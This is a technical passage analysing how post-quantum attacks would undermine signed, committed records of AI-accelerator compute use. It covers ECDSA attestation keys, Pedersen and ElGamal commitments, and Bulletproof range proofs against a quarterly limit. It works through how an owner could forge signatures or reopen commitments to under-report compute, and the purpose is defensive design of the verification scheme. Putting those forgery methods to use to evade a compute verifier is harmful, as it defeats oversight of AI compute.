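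The signature calculation uses the date only as part of the message. An attacker who knows x can write "14 March 2031, 0 hours", hash it, and produce a signature that passes the same check as a real one. An attacker in 2045 could do this for every day of the fleet's life. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a paper on tampering with training data, calls this "harvest-now, forge-later", where someone archives signed files today and forges new ones once a quantum computer is available.

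The nonce does not help rule out a backdated forgery. That requires evidence that the signature existed before some date, whereas the nonce shows that an accelerator signed the report after the customer chose the number. A forger can also copy the nonce from the archived report. NVIDIA's checking service stores each nonce for 24 hours to catch replayed reports, which is enough for a live check but useless for an archive.

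Keeping the public keys out of the archive would not help either, because anyone can calculate a short list of possible public keys from one signature and its message by solving the verification equation for the key. The attacker can then try to derive the private key from each candidate, with no time limit.

Scaling Google's 2026 estimate gives 1 to 1.3 hours to break a 384-bit key on a fast superconducting machine. If all 10,000 accelerators in the fleet ran continuously for a quarter, the owner could get under the limit by breaking the keys of 843 of them and replacing their readings with zeros. Breaking 843 keys would take five to six and a half weeks, and breaking all 10,000 would take 14 to 18 months. The faster of the two neutral-atom designs would take 34 days per key, or almost 80 years for 843 keys.

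### One accelerator's key or NVIDIA's

An attacker with a slow quantum computer would do better to attack a key higher up the chain. Someone who breaks the root key, or the key that certifies new devices, can generate a fresh key pair on a laptop and issue a certificate naming it as the key of any accelerator NVIDIA has made. One quantum computation then replaces 10,000, assuming those certificates also use elliptic curves of a similar size. In the hierarchy NVIDIA describes for the security chips in its network switches, each manufacturing facility has its own certificate key. Under that arrangement, breaking one facility's key would expose only the devices it certified, though breaking the root key would still expose all devices.

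A verifier can block this attack by collecting all 10,000 public keys (about 1 MB) before the fleet starts and accepting no others, as in the design O'Gara and colleagues describe. A forged certificate for a new key would then fail, and the attacker would have to break the accelerators' own keys one at a time. However, a court that receives the file in the fifteenth year and has only NVIDIA's root certificate to check it against is not protected. It also needs the list and a reason to believe that nobody has changed it.

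NVIDIA uses other keys to sign all the firmware that runs on the GPU and the lists of approved values. An attacker who breaks the firmware key can load a meter that under-reports, and the false readings will authenticate under the accelerator's genuine identity key. This affects only readings taken after the break date, by accelerators still in service. Forged lists of approved values do endanger old records, because they could make corrupted firmware from 2031 look like an official release.

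### Which old signatures remain good evidence

A signature, like a range proof that a verifier checked in time, is still good evidence for anyone who knows that it existed before the break date. A verifier knows this if it received the signed commitments each day and kept its own copies. If the owner later presents a different signed reading for the same day, the verifier knows that its own copy is older.

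Outsiders see two validly signed readings for the same day and cannot tell which is older. They need evidence of age that does not depend on either party, such as a file hash published at the time. The certificates, revocation answers and lists of approved values need the same kind of evidence, since an attacker could forge all of them after the break date. An archive that preserves only the daily signatures will be hard to check 15 years later, even if nobody has tampered with it.

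Revoking a key after a break does not solve the problem, because a verifier that rejects every signature made with that key loses the genuine ones too. The verifier could reject only signatures made after a certain date, but it would again need to know when each was made. A cautious verifier would also set the cut-off some years before the first public demonstration, since the first party to break the curve may keep the break secret.

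### Whether firmware can repair a chip already sold

Nobody can change the fused key, but firmware can add another one. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's management processors as small programmable controllers that load signed firmware, and these could probably run a post-quantum signature program. The accelerator would generate a new key pair, sign the new public key with its old identity key, and sign all later readings with the new private key.

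The weakness is the old signature that endorses the new key. An owner who recovers an accelerator's elliptic-curve key in 2045 could generate a post-quantum key pair, endorse it with the recovered key, backdate the endorsement to 2031 and sign five years of false readings with quantum-resistant signatures. The verifier therefore has to collect the genuine endorsements before the break date and be able to prove later that it had them by then. For 10,000 accelerators with ML-DSA-87 keys, the list of public keys takes up 26 MB, and a single 32-byte hash commits to the whole list. After the break date, an accelerator can't reliably prove remotely that a new key is its own.

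The new key must also be independent of the old one. The fused private key is the one secret already on the chip, but if firmware derived the new key from it, an attacker who recovered the fused key could repeat the derivation. According to NVIDIA patents that Gu and colleagues cite, only a dedicated security processor can read the H100's fused key. A key added later might be stored with weaker isolation, and the owner, who has the accelerator on its premises, could look for a firmware bug that exposes it.

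Chip and cloud companies are already developing ways to give a device new certificates, mostly for other reasons. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, describes a proposal presented by engineers from Google and AMD in which a device generates a key pair and returns a certificate request tied to its existing identity and the state of its firmware. Data-centre operators could then issue their own certificates. The proposal currently relies on vendor-specific messages, but its designers expect these to be standardised in version 1.5 of SPDM, the protocol through which accelerators deliver attestation reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a simpler feature of the ConnectX-9 network adapter, which has spare slots for customers' certificate chains. These features would make enrolling new keys across a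 fleet easier, but the verifier would still have to preserve evidence of the date.

### ML-DSA

ML-DSA is the lattice-based signature scheme that NIST standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204. Its private key is two vectors, s1 and s2, with small entries. The public key is a large matrix A and the vector t = A·s1 + s2, with all arithmetic modulo 8,380,417. As far as anyone knows, recovering s1 and s2 from A and t is hard even for quantum computers.

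To sign, the accelerator picks a random masking vector y, computes A·y, and hashes the leading digits of the result with the message to get a challenge c. It then computes z = y + c·s1. The verifier computes A·z − c·t, which differs from A·y only by the small amount c·s2, so the leading digits match and, hashed with the message, give the same challenge. If any entry of z is too large, publishing z could leak information about s1, so the accelerator discards the attempt and picks a new y. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026), a paper on signing hardware for spacecraft, gives an expected 4.25 attempts per signature for the smallest version of the scheme and reports a measured average of 4.37 over 80,000 signatures.

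These repetitions make hardware difficult to test. In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a signing circuit that passed all the standard test cases but sometimes failed to check the last one or two numbers in a row of 256. The fault appeared only on the fifth attempt at signing a particular kind of message, and it produced invalid signatures. After fixing it, they ran 301,343 randomised signings without an error. The example fleet makes 18.25 million signatures, so a fault that spoiled one in a million would leave about 18 bad ones, each of which might look like tampering. Park and colleagues point out that nobody can patch such a fault remotely once the chip has been made.

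### SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS

The other three schemes are hash-based. LMS builds a signature from chains of hashes and suits an accelerator that signs once a day. In one common setting, the accelerator hashes the reading to 32 bytes and adds a two-byte checksum. Each of these 34 bytes has its own chain, which runs from a secret value through 255 hashes to a public end. To sign a byte with the value 100, the accelerator reveals the result after 100 hashes. The verifier applies the other 155 and checks that the result matches the public end. A forger could turn 100 into 101 by hashing once more, but that would lower the checksum, so the forger would also have to reverse a hash in another chain.

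Each set of chains can safely sign only one message, so the accelerator prepares many sets and joins their public ends in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root remains, which is the public key. A tree of height 15 covers 32,768 signatures. The next smaller standard tree covers only 1,024 and would run out before the end of the third year. Each signature contains 34 chain values of 32 bytes, a 32-byte random value, 15 hashes that link the set to the root and 12 bytes of labels, for a total of 1,612 bytes. Preparing the larger tree takes about 284 million hashes, or about five minutes at a million hashes a second, and the accelerator does it only once.

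XMSS, a close relative, also has a fixed limit on the number of signatures. Both schemes are called stateful because the signer must remember which sets of secret values it has used. If it signs two different messages with the same set, an attacker can combine the revealed values to forge signatures on other messages. The usual concern is accidental reuse after a careless backup, but here the owner might cause reuse deliberately by cutting the power or restoring old memory contents so that the accelerator signs twice for the same day. The accelerator therefore needs a counter that cannot go backwards, which the usage meter needs anyway. NIST's standard for stateful schemes, SP 800-208, allows signing only in hardware that never exports the private key.

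A daily schedule can also prevent backdated signatures. If set number 400 belongs to day 400 and the accelerator erases that set's secrets after use, nobody can sign for that day again, even by opening the chip and reading its memory. NIST's method derives all the sets from one permanent seed, so this protection would require a variant outside the standard.

SLH-DSA, standardised as FIPS 205, avoids the need for a counter by using a structure so large that the signer can choose a set at random for each message. This makes signatures longer and requires more computation. The smallest version has 7,856-byte signatures and takes about two million hashes to sign. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) gives a range of 17 to 50 KB. That range corresponds to the versions designed for fast signing, which an accelerator doesn't need if it signs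 once a day.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | 18.25 million signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 1.75 GB |
| LMS, height 15 | 56 bytes | 1,612 bytes | 29 GB |
| XMSS, height 16 | 68 bytes | 2,692 bytes | 49 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 60 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 84 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 143 GB |

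The largest total is 82 times the elliptic-curve figure but still fits on an inexpensive portable drive, so storage is a poor reason to keep elliptic curves for a record of this kind.

### One signature for many readings

Merkle trees can also reduce the number of signatures. The accelerator can hash a week's or a quarter's commitments into a tree and sign only the root, instead of signing each day's commitment. If anyone changes a commitment, the root changes and the signature fails. A verifier that holds all the commitments can recompute the root. To prove to anyone else that one day's commitment is in the tree for a 91-day quarter, the owner supplies that commitment and seven hashes (224 bytes).

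| Each accelerator signs | Signatures in five years | LMS, height 15 | ML-DSA-87 | SLH-DSA-128s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 18.25 million | 29 GB | 84 GB | 143 GB |
| Weekly | 2.6 million | 4.2 GB | 12 GB | 20 GB |
| Quarterly | 200,000 | 0.3 GB | 0.9 GB | 1.6 GB |

If an accelerator signs only once a quarter and fails in the last week, up to 91 unsigned commitments are lost. The owner also has more time to interfere with commitments before they are signed. Weekly signing limits the loss to seven days and still cuts total signature storage by a factor of seven. At that rate, choosing SLH-DSA over ML-DSA-87 adds about 8 GB over five years, which is a small amount for a verifier that would rather not depend on lattices.

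One machine could save more space by collecting the commitments of all 10,000 accelerators and signing a single root each day. Five years of ML-DSA-87 signatures would then take up about 8 MB. The verifier would have to trust that machine as much as it trusts the accelerators, because the signature would show only what the machine received, and the machine probably belongs to the owner. Without that trust, the accelerators would still have to sign their own readings.

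Dahme proposes the same combination for training data. The files are hashed into a SHA-256 tree, the root is signed with ML-DSA-65, and a copy of the root goes in a public log that nobody can rewrite. A tree over all 18.25 million commitments in the example would have 25 levels, so a proof that one commitment is in the tree would be 800 bytes long.

### Signing time and silicon area

Any of these schemes is fast enough for daily readings. El-Hadedy and Hwu cite dedicated circuits that make a signature with the smallest version of ML-DSA in 106 to 117 microseconds, while software on a modest embedded processor took 0.89 milliseconds at the median. They also cite a badly divided hardware-software design that needed 1.3 seconds, mostly because its control code included about a second of waiting, but even that would be acceptable once a day.

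Silicon area is harder to estimate, because most published designs run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire. El-Hadedy and Hwu's core uses about 45,000 logic cells and 23 blocks of memory, which do not convert directly to square millimetres. A generous allowance of 100 transistors per logic cell and six per bit of memory gives about 10 million transistors, or roughly 0.01% of the H100's 80 billion. A core for ML-DSA-87 would be larger, as would one protected against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a key from power use or radio emissions, but the area would still be negligible. Designing and testing the circuit and getting it into a product would be the larger effort.

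Side-channel protection matters more here than in most uses because the owner can attach instruments to its own accelerators. Mothukuri and Parizi cite an attack published in 2025 that extracted information from a related lattice scheme using a single power measurement. If an owner could extract the signing key from an ML-DSA circuit in a similar way, it could forge signatures without a quantum computer.

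### Post-quantum roots of trust

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its identity key and checks the first firmware to run. The most relevant open design is Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA develop together for data-centre chips, including GPUs. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the chip derives its identity keys inside protected hardware from a secret seed stored in fuses. This is a better starting point than a fused elliptic-curve key because a chip can hash such a seed to derive separate elliptic-curve and post-quantum keys. An attacker who then breaks the elliptic-curve key learns nothing useful about the post-quantum key.

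Caliptra 2.0 added a circuit for ML-DSA. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) also list a quantum-resistant form of DICE, a standard way to derive device keys from a secret and the firmware's hash. The hardware design for version 2.1 followed on 15 October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). ABI Research, a consultancy, reports that the release includes ML-DSA-87 and countermeasures against side-channel attacks. Caliptra's threat model covers power and electromagnetic measurements but excludes attackers who open the chip's package, which a determined owner might do.

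The related standards now mostly support post-quantum signatures. SPDM has supported ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 1.4, and version 1.85 of the specification for TPM 2.0, the separate security chip found on most server boards, adds ML-DSA. A TPM with a post-quantum key could sign on behalf of an older accelerator in the same server, but it would be signing a reading that arrived over a cable, which the owner can tamper with.

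Government purchasing may speed up adoption. El-Hadedy and Hwu note that the US National Security Agency requires ML-DSA-87 for national security systems and expects new purchases to comply from January 2027. That is three years before the example fleet starts up, so its owner could reasonably ask for accelerators with built-in post-quantum identity keys. A published design doesn't guarantee that products include such a key, though, so a buyer would have to check which key each model uses to sign its attestation reports. An accelerator might use ML-DSA to check its firmware at start-up and still sign those reports with P-384.

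## A Pedersen commitment to a day's or a quarter's compute

A post-quantum signature shows which accelerator published a commitment, but the commitment itself has to stop the owner from later claiming a different number. A Pedersen commitment no longer does this once the owner knows a single discrete logarithm, although the number inside stays secret even from a quantum computer. With the closely related ElGamal commitment, the owner still can't change the number, but a quantum computer can read it. No commitment can guarantee both properties against unlimited computing power, so the designer of a compute record has to choose which one should last.

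### The construction

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, introduced the commitment as part of a method for splitting a secret among several people. In a compute record, everyone uses the same two public generators, g and h. To commit to v hours of use, the accelerator picks a random r and publishes

C = g^v h^r.

The opening is the pair (v, r), which a verifier checks by recomputing C. Exponents are taken modulo N, the number of elements in the group. N must be prime so that division by any nonzero exponent is possible.

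The earlier toy example had 22 elements, which is not a prime number, so this one uses the 11 different powers of 2 modulo 23. Let g = 2 and h = 13. The exponent a that links the generators is 7, because 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. In a real system nobody should know a. For an accelerator that ran for 9 hours, with r chosen as 4, the published commitment is 2^9 × 13^4, which is 16 modulo 23.

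Suppose that it runs for one hour the next day and picks r = 5. It publishes 2^1 × 13^5, which is 8. Anyone can multiply the two commitments to get 16 × 8 = 128, or 13 modulo 23. This is a commitment to 10 hours with the random value 9, since 2^10 × 13^9 is also 13. In general,

g^v₁ h^r₁ × g^v₂ h^r₂ = g^(v₁ + v₂) h^(r₁ + r₂).

In the example fleet, the verifier combines 910,000 commitments each quarter this way, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. The owner adds up the counts and the random values to get the opening of the total. Totals above 10 would wrap around in the toy group, but the fleet's total can't wrap around in a real group, which has about 2^256 elements, because the fleet can use at most 21.84 million accelerator-hours in a quarter. Pedersen also shows that raising a commitment to a fixed power multiplies its contents by that power. A verifier that counts an hour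 on a newer accelerator as three hours can therefore cube that accelerator's commitments.

### Why nobody can read the number

Someone who sees only the commitment 16 might try to work out which number it contains. The table lists every opening that gives 16.

| v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

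Each v has exactly one matching r. The accelerator picked r at random and was equally likely to pick any value in the bottom row, so the commitment gives no reason to prefer one column to another.

The same proof works for a real group. Let C = g^c. Since h = g^a, opening C to v requires an r for which v + ar = c, and exactly one exists for each v, r = (c − v)/a. A quantum computer could find a and c and then compute the r for any v, but it could not determine which pair of v and r the accelerator had used.

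Shor's algorithm breaks the binding property of Pedersen commitments, but people often think it breaks their secrecy. Communitycoins (2026), in *Post-quantum confidential transactions*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, attributes that secrecy to the discrete logarithm problem and concludes that the algorithm would expose the hidden amounts. Torben Pedersen himself writes in *Pedersen Commitments*, an article for the blockchain company Concordium, that a quantum computer could open a commitment in several ways but could not extract personal data from old ones.

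The confusion probably comes from encryption, where an attacker can store messages today and read them after the break date. The same danger applies to the openings if an accelerator sends them to its owner over a link that uses elliptic-curve key exchange, because anyone who recorded the traffic could later decrypt it and read the daily counts. The random values also have to be properly random. If the accelerator's generator could produce only a few million values of r, an attacker could try each one with each of the 25 possible counts and see which pair gave C.

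### How the owner can change the number

An owner who knows a can read off a different column of the table. It has the true opening (v, r) and wants to claim v' instead, so it needs an r' for which v' + ar' = v + ar. The answer is

r' = r + (v − v')/a.

In the toy case, the owner wants to turn 9 hours into 3. Dividing by 7 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 8, because 7 × 8 = 56, which is 1 modulo 11. So r' = 4 + 6 × 8 = 52, which is 8 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2^3 × 13^8, gets 16 and accepts.

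The owner cannot do this without knowing a. The exponent can be calculated from any two different openings of one commitment, as a = (v − v')/(r' − r). Here (9 − 3)/(8 − 4) is 6/4, which is 7 modulo 11. Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can therefore also compute the discrete logarithm, so binding is exactly as strong as the discrete logarithm problem for these two generators.

If the owner rewrites some of a quarter's daily counts and adjusts each random value by the formula, the new values still sum to a valid opening of the quarter's commitment, with the new total, so the verifier cannot catch the owner by comparing the days with the quarter. The false r' doesn't look suspicious either, because it is as random as the original r. The verifier can prove a forgery only if it has kept the true opening of the same commitment, perhaps from an earlier spot check. It could then publish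 both openings, but this would also reveal a to everyone else who holds openings.

In *sVote*, a voting system that the company Scytl built for Swiss Post, votes could be altered undetected because the servers could know the exponent. The servers shuffled the encrypted votes and used a generalised Pedersen commitment to prove that they had not altered any. Each server made its own generators by raising g to a random exponent that it picked and could keep. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, used this to produce proofs that passed verification although the votes had changed. The system's formal security proof had assumed that the shuffle was sound. Because of the shuffle flaw and others, the Swiss did not use sVote in the referendum of May 2019 or the federal elections that October.

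### One computation for every commitment

The usual remedy is to choose the generators by hashing. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau of how cryptographic systems set up their public parameters, describes the method. The designers append 0 to a public constant and hash the result to a group element to get g, then append 1 instead and hash again to get h. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns the value of a. Swiss Post and Scytl adopted a method of this kind after the flaw became public.

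Hashing stops an insider from planting a known exponent, but the exponent a still exists, and a quantum computer can calculate it from g and h. Babbush and colleagues name Pedersen commitments among the systems open to an on-setup attack, in which the attacker runs Shor's algorithm once, here on h to find a. After that, opening a commitment to a different value takes one subtraction, one division and one addition, which a laptop can do for all 18.25 million commitments in seconds. An owner without a quantum computer could buy the 32-byte exponent from someone who has one.

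An outsider who knows the exponent still can't use the formula for r', because it starts from a true opening, which the outsider doesn't have. To open one of the owner's commitments to a number of its own choosing, a rival state would first have to compute c, the discrete logarithm of that commitment, with another quantum run. The owner needs only one run for the whole archive. An owner that had destroyed its openings early would also need another run for each commitment, but the verifier cannot check that no copy of the openings survives.

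People may eventually notice that money has been forged. Babbush and colleagues describe an attack on Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom, in which thieves withdraw more than they deposited and nobody notices until the pool is empty. A compute record has no balance that could run out, so forging one doesn't produce even this late warning.

### Attackers who can afford only a few discrete logarithms

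If the first quantum computers are slow, their owners will have to choose targets carefully. *Intermundium-DL* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2025) examines this situation. The title refers to a period between today, when nobody can compute discrete logarithms in these groups, and a time when attackers can compute as many as they like. During that period, an attacker can compute only a handful and would naturally target public parameters that many people share.

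They give the attacker the discrete logarithms of the shared parameters and ask what it can break. The answers vary widely:

- Okamoto and Katz–Wang signatures lose no security.
- SPAKE2, a protocol that lets two parties set up a secret key from a shared password, still protects users with good passwords.
- Cramer–Shoup encryption keeps a weaker form of its usual guarantee. Whether it also keeps the full guarantee is an open problem.
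- The KOY password protocol and several successors break completely for every user.

The paper covers signatures, encryption and password protocols but does not analyse commitments, so applying it to Pedersen commitments is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because the formula for r' is already a complete attack. In the paper's terms, Pedersen commitments would belong with the KOY protocol.

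The comparison with Okamoto signatures explains why. An Okamoto public key is X = g^s₁ h^s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the private key, so it has the same form as a Pedersen commitment. Bellare and colleagues prove that even an attacker who knows a cannot forge a signature unless they can also forge Schnorr signatures, a standard scheme that does not use h. The attacker starts without a valid pair (s₁, s₂), and knowing a does not supply one. The owner of a fleet already has a valid pair for every commitment, so an owner who knows a can compute a second pair and open the same commitment to a different amount of compute.

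### A new h every quarter

Replacing h regularly would only slow an attacker down. The designers could hash the name of each quarter to get a fresh h, without using extra storage. An attacker would then need 20 quantum runs, instead of one, to break all five years of the example record. Those runs would take less than eight hours at the speeds in Google's 2026 estimate, or about 200 days on the faster neutral-atom design. Batching would reduce both figures, since part of the work depends only on g.

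An owner with something to hide usually wants to change one particular quarter, which still takes only one run, so the defence mainly protects quarters that nobody has much reason to attack.

It also makes the record less useful. If the commitments for two quarters use h₁ and h₂, their product is g^(v₁ + v₂) h₁^r₁ h₂^r₂. This does not have the form g^v h^r, so an ordinary range proof does not apply to it. The owner could open the product by revealing the combined total with r₁ and r₂, but the verifier could then divide h₁^r₁ out of the first quarter's commitment and find that quarter's total. A special proof could avoid this but would make the software more complicated. Even then, an attacker who knew the exponent for either quarter could change the sum.

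If each of the 10,000 accelerators had its own h, an attacker would need 10,000 quantum runs to break all the commitments, but the verifier could no longer add them up across the fleet. Commitments can be added together only if they share the same h, and a single quantum run would then break all of them.

### ElGamal commitments

An ElGamal commitment adds one element to a Pedersen commitment. The accelerator publishes the pair

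(g^r, g^v h^r).

The first element fixes r, because only one exponent below N gives g^r, and the second element then fixes v. No second opening exists, so a quantum computer cannot find one. In the toy case, the commitment to 9 hours is (16, 16), where the two elements happen to be equal. If the owner tries the false opening v' = 3, r' = 8, the second element still matches, but the first does not, because 2^8 is 3 modulo 23 instead of 16.

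ElGamal commitments add in the same way, by multiplying the first elements together and the second elements together. On a 256-bit curve, an ElGamal commitment takes 66 bytes instead of the 33 for a Pedersen commitment, so five years of commitments for the fleet take 1.2 GB instead of 0.6 GB.

These commitments lose their secrecy if anyone can compute discrete logarithms. *Commitment Schemes*, an online textbook chapter, bases that secrecy on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which would then fail. Someone who knows a, the discrete logarithm of h, raises g^r to the power a to get h^r, then divides the second element by h^r to get g^v. In the toy case, working modulo 23, 16^7 is 18, and 16 divided by 18 is 6. Since 2^9 is also 6, the accelerator ran for 9 hours. A real daily count, from 0 to 24 hours, leaves only 25 powers of g to try.

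The on-setup attack therefore works on both kinds of commitment, but it helps different people.

| Someone who knows a | Pedersen | ElGamal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, who has the openings | Can change any number | Gains nothing |
| Outsider, who has only the archive | Gains nothing without a further quantum run per commitment | Can read every number |

### Lasting secrecy or lasting integrity

No commitment scheme can guarantee both hiding and binding for ever. Grin's *Introduction to Switch Commitments* shows why with a thought experiment in which a computer with no limits tries every possible v and r and lists the openings that give C. If only one value of v appears in the list, the computer has learned the committed value, so the commitment was not perfectly hiding. If two or more appear, the computer can open C to any of them, so the commitment was not perfectly binding.

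Pedersen proved a similar result in 1992 for secret sharing, and contrasted his scheme with an earlier one by Paul Feldman. In Feldman's scheme, even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not hand out inconsistent shares, but the secret was safe only while discrete logarithms were hard to compute. Pedersen's scheme protected the secret even against unlimited computing power, but a dealer who could compute discrete logarithms could hand out inconsistent shares.

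The argument assumes a computer with unlimited power, which a quantum computer doesn't have. A commitment can remain both hiding and binding against quantum computers if the weaker of the two properties depends on a problem they cannot solve, such as breaking a hash function. With a scheme that depends on discrete logarithms, though, the designer has to give up one of the properties at the break date.

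Designers of private currencies such as Grin faced this choice and mostly preferred lasting secrecy. According to Grin's documentation, binding has to hold only until the scheme breaks, because the network checks each payment when it is made, but a loss of secrecy would expose every past payment.

This reasoning applies only partly to a compute record. It holds for the quarterly limit, which the verifier checks promptly, but not for later questions about particular days, which the owner answers by opening old commitments. If the record has to settle disputes for 20 years, those commitments must stay binding that long.

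The owner would probably choose Pedersen commitments, which leave the verifier with the loss at the break date, and the verifier would probably choose ElGamal commitments, which leave the owner with it. How much the owner would lose with ElGamal depends on when the break comes. Few competitors in 2050 will care how many hours a since-scrapped accelerator ran on a given day in 2031. But if the break came in the fleet's third year, outsiders could follow its current workload day by day. A government running military projects might object to disclosure at any date.

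The loss of secrecy can also help the verifier. Once someone has published a, anyone can extract a quarter's true total from the combined ElGamal commitment by searching 21.84 million possibilities, without the owner's help. Until then the verifier depends on a range proof, which must be as durable as the commitment if people are to rely on it later. Ruffing and Malavolta (2017), in *Switch Commitments*, note that such proofs are less efficient than those for Pedersen commitments.

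One proposal is to postpone the choice between hiding and binding. The record holds ElGamal pairs, but verifiers treat them as Pedersen commitments and ignore the first element until they doubt that discrete logarithms are still hard to compute. From then on they check both elements. This makes old commitments binding without anyone having to remake them, but a quantum attacker with access to the archive can read the committed values.

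An early version of Grin stored only a 32-byte hash of the extra element. In a compute record, this would do little for secrecy, because a day's count has only 25 possible values. Someone who knows a can try each value of v without further quantum runs, dividing C by g^v and raising the result to the power 1/a. The right guess gives g^r, whose hash matches the stored one. The owner could not change a day's count without finding another r whose g^r has the same hash. But the hashes cannot be added together, so they would not protect a quarter's total unless the owner opened all 910,000 commitments behind it.

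## A Bulletproof that a total lies below a limit

Each quarter, the owner has to show that the fleet's combined Pedersen commitment commits to at most 20 million accelerator-hours, without opening it. A Bulletproof does this in under a kilobyte. But an owner who knows the discrete logarithm of h can make a proof that passes the same check when the real total is 21 million, so a proof that first appears after the break date is evidence only if people know it was made before then. Even a quantum computer can't extract the totals from an old proof.

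### From bits to one equation

Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Bulletproofs*, mainly for cryptocurrencies that hide payment amounts. The proof shows that the number v in the Pedersen commitment C = g^v h^r lies between 0 and 2^n − 1, which means v fits in n binary digits.

Take v = 9 and n = 4. Starting from the units, the bits are b = (1, 0, 0, 1). The prover subtracts 1 from each bit to make a second list, d = (0, −1, −1, 0). The number fits in four bits if three things are true:

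- The inner product of b and (1, 2, 4, 8) is 9. (To take an inner product, multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)
- Each entry of d is one less than the matching entry of b.
- Each entry of b times the matching entry of d is 0. Only 0 and 1 give 0 when multiplied by the number one below them, so every entry of b must be a bit.

That makes nine equations for four bits and 65 for 32 bits. To merge them into one, the prover first commits to b and d, and the verifier then picks two random numbers, y and z. They define two new lists, with entries numbered from i = 0:

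pᵢ = bᵢ − z and qᵢ = y^i (dᵢ + z) + z² 2^i.

If all the equations hold, the inner product of the new lists is

p · q = z² v + δ,

where δ = (z − z²)(1 + y + … + y^(n−1)) − z³(2^n − 1), which the verifier can work out alone. With y = 3 and z = 2, the lists are p = (−1, −2, −2, −1) and q = (6, 11, 25, 86), and their inner product is −164. On the other side, z² v is 36 and δ is −200, which also gives −164.

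A cheating prover with the number 17, which needs five bits, could put a 2 in the eights place and write (1, 0, 0, 2), since 1 + 16 = 17. But 2 × 1 is not 0, so the two sides of the equation differ by 2 × 3³ = 54. If the prover knew y and z in advance, it could choose false digits whose errors cancel out. Because it has to commit first, the errors can cancel only by chance, and in a 256-bit group the probability of that is less than one in 2^240.

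### Masking and halving the lists

The prover can't simply send p, because anyone could add z back and read the bits. It therefore adds a random mask to each list, multiplied by a third random number w that the verifier picks later. The inner product of the masked lists is t = t₀ + t₁w + t₂w², where t₀ is the value that should equal z² v + δ. The prover commits to t₁ and t₂ in two curve points, T₁ and T₂, before it learns w. Afterwards it reveals t and a combined random value τ, and the verifier checks that

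g^t h^τ = C^(z²) × g^δ × T₁^w × T₂^(w²).

No other check uses C. A prover that knew the discrete logarithm of h could exchange powers of g for powers of h, and the equation would then no longer tie the bits to the committed number.

The masked lists are safe to reveal, but for 32 bits they contain 64 numbers, or 2 KB. The prover shortens them by folding each list in half. It splits p into p₁ and p₂, splits q in the same way, receives another random number e, and computes

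p′ = e p₁ + e⁻¹ p₂ and q′ = e⁻¹ q₁ + e q₂.

Multiplying these out gives

p′ · q′ = p · q + e² (p₁ · q₂) + e⁻² (p₂ · q₁).

Before learning e, the prover sends two curve points that fix the two extra products. The verifier can then calculate a commitment to the folded lists from the commitment to the old ones. Five rounds reduce each list from 32 entries to one, and the prover then sends the two remaining numbers.

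The proof relies on the discrete logarithm problem a second time here, because the prover commits to all 64 numbers in a single curve point, the product of 64 public generators, each raised to the power of one number. Many different lists give the same point, so the commitment is binding only while nobody can find two such lists. Bünz and colleagues prove that if a prover could answer four different values of e in each round, simple algebra would recover either the true lists or a discrete-logarithm relation among the generators. They also note that a perfectly binding commitment must be at least as long as its contents. A Bulletproof can therefore be short only by relying on an assumption that a quantum computer breaks.

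In practice, the verifier doesn't have to take part. The prover gets y, z, w and each e by hashing everything it has produced so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The hash must also cover the statement being proved, including C and the size of the range. Otherwise, a prover can get false claims accepted without a quantum computer. An earlier version of the *Bulletproofs* paper described the hashing wrongly.

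### Turning a limit into two ranges

The limit L of 20 million is not a power of two, so the owner proves that both v and L − v fit in 32 bits. The verifier makes the second commitment itself from public values:

g^L / C = g^(L − v) h^(−r).

If v is 21 million, L − v is −1 million. Exponents wrap around at N, so this becomes N − 1,000,000, which is far too large for 32 bits. The proof on v rules out negative totals. If v were −5, L − v would be 20,000,005, which fits in 32 bits, but v itself would wrap to N − 5 and fail. In the example fleet, the accelerators commit only to counts from 0 to 24, so the total could be negative only if someone had corrupted a meter, but the extra proof adds very little overhead.

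A 25-bit range would be enough for 20 million, but the halving is simplest when the number of bits is a power of two, and software often supports only a few sizes. For example, Aptos' *ristretto255_bulletproofs*, a blockchain verifier module, accepts 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits.

### Size and speed

A proof for n bits contains 2 log₂(n) + 4 curve points and five numbers. For 32 bits, they are:

| Part of the proof | Curve points | Numbers |
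|---|---|---|
| Commitments to the bits and the masks | 2 | |
| T₁ and T₂ | 2 | |
| t, τ and one more combined random value | | 3 |
| Five rounds of halving | 10 | |
| Last entries of the two lists | | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 5 |

At 32 bytes each, these 19 items take 608 bytes. A 64-bit proof has one more round and takes 672 bytes. Bünz and colleagues list 610 and 675 bytes because each point on their curve, secp256k1, needs an extra bit. Points on P-256 usually take 33 bytes, which makes the sizes 622 and 688 bytes.

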